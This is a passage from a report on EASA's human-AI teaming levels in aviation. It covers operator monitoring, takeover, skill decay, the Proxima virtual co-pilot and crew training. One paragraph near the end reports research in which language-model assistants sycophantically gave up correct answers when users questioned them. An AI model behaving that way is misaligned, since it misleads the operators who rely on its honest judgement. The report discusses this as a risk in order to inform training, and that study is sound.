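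The text leaves two questions open. The first is whether HF-04 applies to cooperative systems. A note at the start of the same chapter describes its objectives as applicable to systems that support collaboration, but the explanation of HF-04 refers to Level 2A. An applicant with a cooperative system would be wise to assume that HF-04 applies. The second question is what happens if the operator is distracted and does not answer. A system that requests validation presumably waits, which holds up the work, whereas a system that offers a veto goes ahead unchecked. Waiting is safer for a taxi route, since an aircraft can stand still for a moment, but during a landing a pause could be more dangerous than either choice the operator could make.

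EASA does not specify how many seconds an operator should have to veto an action, and no single number could fit every task. The designer has to add up the time an operator needs to notice the message, understand it, decide and reach the control, then compare the total with the time until the action can no longer be undone.

A cross-check between two people depends on each person looking separately. If the assistant sets the flaps using a speed reading from a faulty sensor, and the pilot checks the setting against the same sensor, they will agree and both be wrong.

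### Boeing's auto-taxi system

EASA's March 2024 guidance stated that, outside research, there was no compelling example of a Level 2 system based on machine learning that could serve as a reference. The nearest real case it describes is an experimental system that taxis an airliner around an airport, which Boeing was developing and studying with EASA under a partnership contract.

The system receives ground control's instructions by radio, picks out those addressed to its flight and checks that they are valid. It reads the clearance (permission to taxi by a certain route) back to the controller and can ask for clarification. It locates the aircraft on the airport map, plans a route and displays it. Once the crew confirms the route and activates the system, it operates the thrust, brakes and nosewheel steering. A laser scanner detects obstacles, and the system stops, follows them or goes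 around them. Boeing planned to add cameras to identify the obstacles. If ground control changes the clearance on the way, the system adjusts the route and reads the change back. It holds short of runways and other marked points unless the clearance allows it to continue. It stops the aircraft at the gate, and the crew can override or disconnect the system at any time before then.

The crew's goal is to reach the gate safely. The system performs the same tasks each time the aircraft taxis, and the pilots activate, monitor and override it. The pilots must also make sure that its airport maps are current, know of any temporary notices such as a closed taxiway, and judge whether conditions are suitable for using it, because the system cannot do these things itself. They are also responsible for approving the route before the system follows it. The worked scenario at Seattle-Tacoma airport includes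 that approval at the start, but does not mention it when a clearance changes partway through the taxi. A crew would need to know whether the aircraft will turn on to the new route at once or wait for their approval.

In its entry for operator training, Boeing assumes the usual two pilots with training requirements similar to today's, except that the pilot who would normally steer now monitors the system and overrides it if necessary. The expected benefits include less work for the crew, because one pilot watches instead of controlling the aircraft. Boeing treats the change as only removing work from the pilot's job, which is hard to accept given the research on monitoring.

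The readback, which lets the controller catch a misheard instruction, complicates the classification because the system sends it without a pilot's approval. In its account of the case, EASA acknowledges that this gives the system some authority, and that partial authority for the human is the mark of Level 2B. It still classifies the system as 2A because it holds that a system belongs at the level it matches most closely, and that one or a few features of a higher level should not move it up. This conflicts with EASA's own classification rules, which favour the higher level.

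There is a case for the lower level. The same rules warn against splitting a system into small functions and classifying it by one of them, and the crew can hear a wrong readback and correct it by radio within seconds. However, the controller may begin moving other aircraft as soon as the readback sounds right. It would be sensible to enter cooperation in the teaming record and note the readback as an exception, so that the crew practises listening for errors in it.

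### How much checking one person can do

Taxiing involves few separate decisions, so a crew could probably check them all. A controller with a busier system might not be able to check every decision. The following figures are invented for illustration and do not come from EASA.

Suppose an air traffic control system automatically issues clearances to climb, descend or turn, and the controller needs 40 seconds to check each one by looking at the aircraft, its neighbours and the new level. Checking takes 16 minutes at 24 clearances an hour, 40 minutes at 60, and the full hour at 90.

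The queue becomes a problem before checking fills the whole hour. Suppose the clearances arrive at random and the controller checks them in order. By standard queueing theory, the average wait before a check begins is then half the 40-second checking time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the hour spent checking.

| Clearances per hour | Time spent checking | Average wait before a check begins |
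|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 45 | 30 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 60 | 40 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 80 | 53 minutes | 160 seconds |

At 60 clearances an hour, the average check ends 80 seconds after the clearance appears. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute could climb nearly 2,700 feet in that time, and controllers often keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically. The controller would still check every decision, but many vetoes would come too late. Holding each clearance until the controller had checked it would prevent late vetoes but delay traffic.

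The table also assumes that the controller has nothing else to do. Shortening each check to ten seconds would cut the time for 60 checks to ten minutes, but in ten seconds a controller can probably confirm little more than that the clearance looks normal.

Fully checking a decision repeats most of the work of making it. If a controller needs 50 seconds to work out and issue a clearance by hand, a 40-second check saves only ten seconds. Cooperation therefore reduces the workload substantially only if the operator checks some of the decisions, either a sample or just the unusual cases. The AI then decides the remaining cases without anyone's approval, which is close to the partial authority of Level 2B, although the system keeps its 2A label because the operator could have checked. EASA's September 2026 conference paper describes Level 2 as automatic decisions or actions "under human oversight",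 which covers both a controller who checks every clearance and one who checks one in five. An applicant could resolve this ambiguity by stating how many decisions an hour it expects the operator to check and how long each check takes.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described how designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. People are poorly suited to monitoring. She cited Norman Mackworth's wartime and post-war research, in which observers became less likely to notice rare signals after about half an hour. Taking over requires skills the operator no longer practises, in a situation too unusual for the automation to handle.

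She also anticipated the problem with directed authority. If engineers install a computer because it uses more information to decide better or faster than a person, the operator cannot check in real time that its decisions are correct, and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested monitoring in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the engine gauges for faults. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing faults the routine had missed.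 When watching the gauges was their only task, they noticed nearly all of them. Operators therefore seem to give their attention to the tasks that demand it, which is worrying when a system is meant mainly to free them for other work.

*Vigilance Impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) studied airline pilots carrying out routine monitoring duties and did not find the steady decline over time seen in laboratory observers. Pilots missed things after other tasks interrupted them. When nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered, mostly when it would do no harm, but also when it did. Shorter watches, which would cure a steady decline, would do little about interruptions or mind wandering.

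Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as a machine takes on later stages of a task or does more within a stage. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better as long as the system worked, and their workload tended to fall. When the system failed, they performed worse and had poorer situation awareness. These drawbacks were most likely to appear once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In EASA's terms, that boundary lies between Levels 1A and 1B, so every cooperative system is past it.

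The experiments in that analysis varied widely in task and setting, and the researchers summarised effects by statistical significance, so the analysis shows the direction of the trade-off better than its size. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) questioned whether the trade-off holds for professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they reported that operators in a realistic nuclear process-control simulation did not show the expected pattern. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year that the study was not a proper test, objecting to its choice of automation, its lack of a measure of routine performance, the way it assessed situation awareness, and possibly too few participants. They also argued that the operators' own ratings supported the trade-off.

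The objection about statistical power is serious, because studies with licensed operators are usually small and can easily miss a real effect. Still, the trade-off is better established for laboratory tasks than for control rooms. A cautious applicant would assume that the trade-off applies in control rooms and look for signs of it in its own trials.

### Taking over

Air France flight 447 is a well-known case of a crew failing to take over successfully from automation. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot, which was conventional automation rather than AI, disconnected as designed because the speed readings were unreliable. The crew then had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with the same readings. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard.

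Researchers have measured handovers most often in road transport. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 drivers in a simulator take back control from an automated car at 70 miles an hour, when nothing dangerous was happening. The slowest drivers needed more than 20 seconds and the quickest about two. Drivers who were reading took longer on average. This variation matters more to a designer than the average, because a warning that gives the typical driver enough time may leave the slowest with far too little. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that people took over faster in urgent situations, when they had no phone or tablet in their hands, and after an audible or vibrating request. They were also faster if they had already done a takeover in the same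 experiment, which suggests that even a little practice helps.

These studies mostly measure how quickly drivers respond to a request. The hardest case in cooperation is when the system makes no request because it has not detected its own error. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (2024) found many such cases when it closed its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. In 211 of the 467 relevant crashes it identified, the front of the car struck another vehicle or an obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. These crashes show that a person at the controls with full authority to intervene may not do so. The figures do not measure how often drivers fail to intervene, because they exclude drives that ended safely. They also come from private motorists, who have no training in supervising automation.

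*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they practised regularly. The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way when the emergencies came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the emergencies were unexpected. They had learned the responses but had little practice in recognising when to use them. A course in which the instructor announces that the auto-taxi system is about to fail would probably also give trainees little practice in recognising when to respond.

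### Which manual skills fade

The pilot who takes over also has to perform the task. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) examined this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts had strayed from the flight more often while the automation was on tended to do worse on such tasks.

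The study tested each pilot once and has no record of how well they performed before they became used to automation. It cannot prove that their cognitive skills declined, because some pilots may never have had strong ones. Still, the link with straying thoughts suggests that how pilots supervise the automation affects which skills they retain.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) reached a less reassuring conclusion about manual flying skill. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach manually, using only the basic instrument needles, and measured how far each strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school. Long-haul crews make few landings a month, so many experienced captains lack recent practice. The comparison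 is between existing groups, which may also differ in other ways, such as aircraft type or fatigue.

These two results conflict less than they seem to. An instructor may grade a pilot's flying "acceptable" even when measured deviations show a loss of precision. A pilot may well fly an approach safely but less exactly than before, and may also be slow to notice that an instrument has failed. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of earlier studies of skill decay in general and found, as Casner did, that cognitive tasks suffer more from lack of use than physical ones. After more than a year without practice, average performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations, a very large loss.

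It is clearer how to maintain these skills than how to restore them. Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend extra manual training for long-haul crews, or rostering them on short-haul flights as well. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to promote manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. Neither simulator study gave its pilots extra practice and measured the gain, so the number of hours of hand flying needed to restore a given level of precision is still a matter of judgement. Hand flying alone is also unlikely to be enough. A pilot who flies manually with the moving map switched on practises controlling the aircraft, a skill Casner found mostly intact, but not keeping track of position.

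The auto-taxi system would probably have the same effect. A pilot who lets it steer for a year will no doubt still be able to steer by hand, but may find it harder to build a mental picture of the airport from a spoken clearance and the signs outside. The crew will need that skill when construction has changed the taxiways and the system stops at a junction it cannot resolve.

### What a cooperating operator has to practise

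Monitoring, like checking advice, depends on an expectation formed in advance. Before activating the system, a taxiing crew could say aloud that the aircraft should turn left at the second junction and stop before the runway. A wrong turn would then contradict what a pilot has just said. The crew also needs to know how the system normally behaves, such as how close it comes to an obstacle before braking. Otherwise, they can be alarmed by ordinary behaviour or mistake a late reaction for a normal one.

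Whether to veto an action depends on the delay or risk the veto would cause. Stopping an aircraft on a taxiway delays it by perhaps a minute, so the crew can do it on a mild suspicion. Interrupting an automatic landing a few feet above the runway could be riskier than letting it finish. Operators therefore need agreed limits for each phase, for example a height below which they either go around or leave the system alone, and enough practice with the veto that using it doesn't feel like an accusation or a failure. EASA asks applicants to record the system's interactions with the operator, so a training department could find out how often crews intervene, though a year without a veto might mean either that the system made no errors or that nobody was checking.

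To take over, the operator must know which control disconnects the system and what state the aircraft will be in afterwards. If the auto-taxi system disconnects in a turn, for example, the pilot has to know whether the nosewheel keeps its angle. Practice should include failures without a warning or an announcement from the instructor, since the results of Casner, Geven and Williams suggest that recognising the failure is the weakest part of the response.

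Finally, the operator has to be able to do the whole task by hand, including the mental work. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process themselves for a short period in each shift, or practise on a realistic simulator if that is impossible. She expected the most reliable systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. An airline could have its crews taxi manually on a fixed share of flights. In the simulator, it could also remove the electronic airport map, so that crews must find the gate from the clearance, a paper chart and the signs.

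## Collaboration: the operator and the AI share a goal and change the division of work

In collaboration, tasks move between the pilot and the AI system during the flight, whereas a pilot who cooperates with the system can learn before take-off which tasks it will carry out. A collaborating system also makes some decisions without asking. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, AI may stop being "just more automation" at this point. When that paper appeared in January 2025, no AI-based system in civil aviation shared tasks with people on its own initiative, negotiated with them or changed priorities. The evidence on Level 2B therefore comes from design guidance, simulators and experiments in other fields.

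### One descent, step by step

In EASA's descent example, the pilot and the AI share the goal of managing the flight profile, with the AI holding speed and the pilot holding attitude and trim. If the pilot lowers the nose to meet a height restriction, the aircraft accelerates. The AI then extends the airbrakes to hold the speed, which makes the aircraft sink even faster. The aircraft could pass through the height it was supposed to hold even though both did their own jobs correctly. In a cooperative system, the designers would have to write a rule for this case in advance. In collaboration, the pilot can say that the aircraft must be at 10,000 feet by a certain point, the system can reply that it cannot hold the present speed on so steep a path, and they can agree to slow down first. EASA therefore treats communication as essential at Level 2B.

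The division of work can then change. The table below shows an invented continuation, in which the allocation scheme covers speed, radio and checklists.

| Event | The AI holds | The pilot holds |
|---|---|---|
| The descent begins | Speed | Attitude, trim, radio, checklists |
| A hydraulic warning appears and the pilot hands over the radio | Speed, radio | Attitude, trim, checklists |
| The pilot finishes the checklist and takes the radio back | Speed | Attitude, trim, radio, checklists |
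| The pilot decides to fly the final approach by hand | Nothing | Attitude, trim, speed, radio, checklists |

The pilot keeps control of attitude and trim throughout because this scheme doesn't cover them. A pilot who asked the system to "take the aircraft" during the hydraulic problem would get no help, so the pilot has to know the limits of the scheme as well as the current pattern. If either party can hold each of ten tasks, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns. Many would make no sense, but nobody could memorise the rest from a table.

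The pilot has only partial ("supervised") authority, so the AI might extend the airbrakes without asking, and the pilot would find out from the display or the change in the aircraft's motion.

EASA does not specify which decisions a 2B system may make alone, so an applicant would have to list them. For the descent, the list might allow the system to use the airbrakes freely but require approval for a new target speed. Without such a list, a pilot may wait for a request that the system never makes.

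### What the system must do and what the operator does in return

Eight of EASA's human-factors objectives describe the abilities of a collaborative system (a ninth, HF-04, covers cross-checks). They are written for designers, but each implies some work for the operator.

HF-01 requires the system to form its own representation of the situation from data about the environment, the equipment and the operator, and to project it a short way into the future. The system needs the right data for every division of work it might enter. For example, an AI that could be handed the radio at any moment has to follow the radio traffic throughout. The operator has to tell the system whatever its sensors cannot detect. A camera can detect that the pilot is looking at the weather radar, but the pilot has to say that she has decided to pass north of the storm.

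Under HF-02, the system uses its representation of the situation to improve the operator's awareness, giving information that suits the phase of the operation and the operator's current task. EASA expects operators to turn to the system for this information because it can monitor far more parameters than they can. Operators therefore need to keep using some independent source, or their own picture of the situation will gradually become a copy of the system's.

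HF-03 requires shared situation awareness. The shared picture must reflect the operator's, and the system must be able to change its representation when the operator asks. This lets a pilot correct a system that has the wrong runway, but it also lets a pilot who has the wrong runway overwrite a correct entry, which removes the disagreement that could have exposed the mistake. Operators should therefore check why the system differed before they correct it.

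HF-06 covers abnormal situations, such as a system failure or extreme weather. The system has to identify the problem, find the root cause, propose a solution and describe the consequences. EASA gives the example of an AI that issues clearances to aircraft by voice. It should be able to determine that a transmitter has failed and that nobody is receiving its messages. Sometimes the right solution is to switch the AI off, and the system should then tell the controller which information will no longer be available.

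This diagnosis covers only the work allocated to the system, so the operator has to find faults everywhere else. The system must also be able to process arguments from the operator. For example, a controller who has just heard a pilot answer one of the AI's messages has evidence that the transmitter works, and should tell the system.

EASA's HF-05 covers complex situations in normal operations. Under stress, people can fix on one solution and stop considering others, which psychologists call cognitive tunnelling. The system should predict the outcome of the operator's current plan and, if it has a better one, present it with reasons. EASA suggests comparing the plans by time, workload, distance flown or time at the preferred altitude. The operator can accept or reject the proposal, and the system must be able to act on a rejection.

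When an operator rejects a plan, the system could drop the subject, offer the next-best plan or repeat the first one more forcefully. EASA does not specify which. Whichever the system does, it helps if the operator gives a reason. For example, if a controller rejects a proposed route and explains that the military has just closed that airspace, the system can exclude every route through it, which it could not do from a refusal alone.

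HF-08 requires the system to propose alternatives and support its position. It also describes two ways for the operator and the AI to reach agreement. They can work on a solution together, or work separately and compare answers when both are ready. Working separately takes longer, but it keeps the system from influencing the operator's answer, as long as the operator finishes that answer before looking at the system's.

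#### Flagging poor decisions

Under HF-07, the system should detect poor decisions by the operator in a time-critical situation, then alert and assist. EASA suggests the system could recognise such situations from the phase of flight, the rate at which the operator uses the controls, or stress in the operator's voice. The system should judge a decision by the information the operator had, and alert the operator early enough to act.

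False alarms could make this function useless. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in every 100 hurried decisions is poor, and that the system flags 90% of the poor decisions and 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, it flags nine of the ten poor ones and 99 of the 990 good ones, so only nine of the 108 alerts, about 8%, are justified. To make half of the alerts justified, the system would have to flag fewer than 1% of the good decisions. A pilot who has learned that most alerts are wrong will probably ignore the next one, even if it is justified. The operator's part is to pause and check one relevant fact after each alert, a habit that will last only if the alerts are usually useful.

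#### Reassigning tasks

EASA's HF-09 requires the system to be able to change the division of work itself, accept a change from the operator, or both. EASA distinguishes large changes, such as having the AI handle radio communications for the rest of the flight, from small ones, such as asking it to run a single check while the pilot is talking to a controller. The operator and the AI each need to know how much of the situation the other is aware of.

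The operator has to make every handover explicit. Pilots already do this when they hand each other the flight controls, by saying "you have control" and "I have control". Without a similar exchange, the pilot and the system might both adjust the speed, or neither might.

Ordinary speech between the operator and the AI can lead to two kinds of error. EASA calls it misunderstanding when the listener misses part of the literal meaning, for instance because the radio cut out, and misinterpretation when the listener fills a gap in a way the speaker did not intend. "Take it down to six" could be misinterpreted as referring to a speed, a height or a flap setting. With ordinary speech, the pilot doesn't have to learn a command syntax, but formal phrases would be safer for handovers.

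### Proxima, a virtual co-pilot

A task force of EASA's Scientific Committee invented Proxima, a virtual co-pilot that would let one person fly a large airliner. EASA presents it as a first description of what Level 2B might eventually achieve.

Proxima would configure the aircraft (including the landing gear), enter the route into the flight management system, handle communication, and identify and manage failures. It would track what the pilot does and which displays the pilot can see, and adjust its level of support to match. It would also estimate the pilot's workload and detect incapacitation. Its possible inputs include speech, gestures, eye movements, grip on the controls, sweat on the skin, and heart and brain signals.

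In EASA's scenario, a pilot is flying alone from Paris to Frankfurt. At about 10,000 feet in the descent, the automatic flight control system fails, the autopilot disconnects, and the pilot decides to fly the approach by hand. The AI, Proxima, monitors the aircraft and the pilot. Depending on what it detects, it may start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or talk to the air traffic controller. The pilot and Proxima share a goal, and Proxima takes over tasks because flying by hand leaves the pilot little attention for them.

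The case is unfinished in places. In the scenario, Proxima monitors an autopilot that has supposedly failed. The expected benefits, about confirming a radio frequency when the audio is poor, seem to be left over from the radio tool. According to its heading, one part of the document should include an operational domain, but it does not.

A more serious gap is that Proxima is supposed to detect when the pilot is incapacitated, but EASA does not describe what happens next. At Level 2 the operator must always be able to intervene, and an unconscious pilot cannot. If Proxima then chose an airport and landed there by itself, it would become a Level 3 system, because EASA classifies a system by its highest capability. A separate emergency landing system without machine learning could avoid this, since EASA's classification would not count it. Some small aircraft already have automatic landing systems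 that a passenger can start.

The entry for the pilot lists only today's expertise plus "additional training" to deal with the AI and the new kind of operation. The air traffic controller's role and skills stay the same, except that the controller has to be aware that they are talking to an AI and tell the pilot if it seems to be malfunctioning. This is a new monitoring duty, and the controller sees none of the system's displays.

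### What EASA's research on smaller crews concluded

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other sleeps, and eventually single-pilot airliners. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether these operations could be as safe as flying with two pilots. The researchers ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, surveyed pilots and interviewed manufacturers. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that the cruise proposal would be as safe.

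One reason was the loss of cross-checks, for which the team found no adequate replacement. In one scenario from the failure experiments, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport. The mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through a structured decision method together. Under HF-07, a collaborative system should catch poor decisions like this one when time is short. However, the result is probably weak evidence about such a system, because the researchers used existing cockpits and manufacturers had withheld the details of their planned support systems.

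Incapacitation was also hard to detect. In a 1971 simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, human crew members needed an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No single instrument can yet detect every form of incapacitation. The researchers also expected pilots to reject intrusive sensors such as those that record heart or brain activity, which are on Proxima's list of possible inputs. Waking the second pilot may not bring help quickly, because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes.

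Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) reached a similar conclusion in the companion study of flights with only one pilot on board, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*. They argued that the aircraft would have to be able to fly almost autonomously in case the pilot collapsed. The pilot would then mostly monitor, and make decisions in unforeseen events. This would leave the pilot with much less to do than in the Proxima scenario and bring back the monitoring problems of cooperation.

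An earlier NASA experiment is somewhat more encouraging about what one pilot can do. Bailey, Kramer and colleagues (2017), in *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations*, compared crews of different sizes in a motion simulator with present-day equipment. Pilots overcame the simulated failures in every crew arrangement, but single pilots had a much higher workload and rated safety and their own performance lower.

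*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported in January 2025 that EASA had already delayed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) covered the results that June. EASA now wants to develop and evaluate advanced flight-deck technology in cockpits with two pilots, and treats a "smart cockpit" that could support new kinds of operation as a longer-term prospect. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further, maintaining that automation can add safety for two pilots but cannot make up for a missing one. The federation's members have jobs at stake, but the research so far gives it no reason to change its position.

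If collaborative AI reaches airliners, it will therefore probably begin in cockpits that already have two pilots. Both pilots would need to know which tasks the AI is responsible for, and the airline would have to decide whether either pilot or only the captain may reassign tasks. Proxima's design does not cover this case.

### Do people and AI perform better together?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

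When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually did better than either alone. In one study of bird photographs, people classified 81% correctly, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding a person usually lowered its performance. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI.

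In more than 95% of the human-AI systems the meta-analysis covered, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision, which is Level 1B in EASA's terms. Only three of the experiments divided subtasks between the person and the AI beforehand. The meta-analysis is good evidence against assuming that a team will outperform its better member, but it contains almost no evidence about reassigning tasks.

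Later trials with language models are closer to collaboration because the two sides exchange views. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases, some with ordinary reference tools and others with a GPT-based system. The system made its own diagnosis, then described where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. Clinicians with ordinary tools scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. The exchange helped the clinicians, but they did not outperform the AI alone.

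A system that is accurate in tests can also lose most of its value when people have to communicate with it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when they received the scenario directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that could use any other source. The participants had no medical training and were not taught how to use the models, so trained operators would probably do better.

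Aviation experiments are fewer and smaller. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied 32 professional pilots deciding where to divert. The system gave them a finished recommendation, relevant information continuously as they worked on the problem, or both. Continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and combining it with recommendations led to faster decisions. These results favour an AI that contributes throughout the decision over one that only gives a recommendation at the end.

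*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three-person teams operating a simulated drone. The pilot was an AI agent in ten teams, an inexperienced person in ten, and an experienced experimenter in ten. The teams with the AI pilot did as well on the overall mission as those with an inexperienced human pilot, but processed targets less efficiently. The teams with the experienced pilot did better than either. The agent predates today's language models, so the result is a poor guide to what current systems could do. The study remains useful because the AI had a real share of the work, and because an experienced human partner gave the team something the AI did not.

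None of these experiments tested a licensed crew that reassigned tasks with an AI during a realistic emergency, so the claim that Level 2B improves safety is still unproven.

### Is the AI a teammate?

EASA writes that AI systems "will soon become teammates", but on the next page it uses "situation representation" instead of "situation awareness" for the machine, to avoid personifying AI.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists what a machine must do to work in a team. It must be predictable, accept direction, make its status and intentions obvious, interpret those of others, negotiate goals, help to manage everyone's attention and keep the effort of coordination low. These requirements rest on a "basic compact", an agreement, often unspoken, to work toward the joint goal and to warn the others if one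 cannot continue. An autopilot that silently corrects a growing imbalance until it runs out of control travel, and then disconnects, does not meet the terms of this compact. "Team player" in this sense is a standard that a machine can fail, and most of EASA's objectives resemble items on the list.

The US Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, makes avoiding personification a guiding principle of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). It wants safety assurance to treat AI as a tool and to keep people's responsibilities separate from the tool's capabilities. Otherwise, responsibility might seem to pass to something that cannot bear it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman similarly argues that AI systems should be designed as "super-tools" that enhance what people can do. *Concept for a Future Digital Co-Pilot from a Teamwork Perspective*, by Papenfuß,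 Bruder and Rankova, contrasts his view with research on human-AI teaming, which takes human teams as its model.

Defenders of the term "teaming" can reply that it does not change who is responsible, since EASA holds the human accountable throughout Level 2. They can also argue that "tool" describes Level 2B badly, because a Level 2B system can propose another plan or take over the radio, and an operator who thinks of it as a tool may not tell it what he intends to do.

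Shneiderman answers the second point by arguing that a high degree of automation is compatible with a high degree of human control. Digital cameras, for example, set focus and exposure automatically while the photographer decides what to photograph and when. On this view, designers could build everything EASA asks for and describe it as functions of a tool. However, a photographer is not expected to supervise the camera's decisions while doing something else, so the comparison fits cooperation better than collaboration.

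The best argument against the word is the expectations it creates. Papenfuß and colleagues point out that trust can replace explanation in human aviation teams because colleagues assume that the other person is an expert. People also listen for stress or a lack of confidence in a colleague's voice, but a synthetic voice may sound the same whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. *Human Factors Requirements* raises a similar worry about language models, which can feel like people to talk to even though they have no understanding. Proxima's name and conversation would encourage that feeling.

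Walliser, de Visser and colleagues tested the label "teammate" in *Team Structure and Team Building Improve Human-Machine Teaming With Autonomous Agents* (2019). Participants who considered their partner a teammate instead of a tool felt and behaved more like members of a team, but they did not perform better. In a second experiment, pairs performed better when they set goals and clarified roles before starting. The label therefore seems to matter less than whether the operator has worked out who does what. Since the label brings false expectations and no measured performance gain, the FAA's advice is the safer choice for manuals and courses, while Klein's list is the better guide for designers.

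### What a collaborating operator has to practise

Operators have to say what they intend to do before they do it. Human crews already say some of this aloud, but they leave much unspoken because an experienced colleague can guess it. A pilot could practise giving the system the goal, the constraint and the next step in a sentence or two, such as "We're landing in Frankfurt. We need to be below 10,000 feet in eight miles, so I'll slow down first." Asking the system to repeat the plan back would show whether it had registered it correctly.

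Operators also have to argue with a machine, which differs from arguing with a colleague. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants tended to agree with users and sometimes abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it. Those models are old, and a certified system might behave differently. But if a co-pilot built on a language model backs down, the pilot cannot take this as confirmation of being right. Asking for the evidence, such as which sensor shows the fault, is better than asking whether the system is sure. The pilot should also be able to reject a proposal quickly, with a reason if there is time.

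Keeping track of who holds which task is a separate skill. A display of the current allocation helps, and so do fixed phrases for handing over and taking back tasks. An instructor could freeze the simulator at an unexpected moment and ask the pilot to list the tasks the AI holds. Some freezes should follow changes the system made by itself, since the pilot is most likely to miss those.

Airlines teach crew resource management, which covers communication, workload management and shared decision-making between people. According to Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, EASA proposed a separate course for single-pilot operations in 2014, with at least 8 hours of initial training on complex aircraft compared with 24 for multi-pilot crews. Its topics include situation awareness, decision-making, startle, and coordination with staff outside the cockpit. The shorter course makes sense when nobody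 else is in the cockpit, but a pilot flying with a system like Proxima would have a partner to coordinate with and would probably need more of the multi-pilot material.

Some crew training would have to change for work with an AI. Crew members learn to notice when a colleague sounds hesitant or has stopped responding. With a machine, they would need to read its confidence indications and recognise when its input data are out of date. Junior pilots learn to challenge a captain who may take offence, but they may hesitate to overrule an AI for a different reason, which is that it has been right for months.

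*The Impact of Training on Human-Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of such training. Thirty teams of three flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft, with a member of the research staff on each team playing an autonomous agent. Before the missions, some teams received coordination training, in which one member exchanged information in a timely way to build the same habit in the others. Other teams learned about the agent's shortcomings so that they would trust it to the right degree, and the rest received control training. The researchers then introduced failures of the automation and of the agent.

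The teams with coordination training volunteered more information relative to what they had to request, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. The teams that had learned about the agent's weaknesses reported steadier trust in it but performed no better than the control group. Each group had only about ten teams, and a person played the AI, which may have made coordination easier than it would be with a real one. Still, the result suggests that an airline should spend more of a course on practising exchanges with the system than on lectures about its limits.

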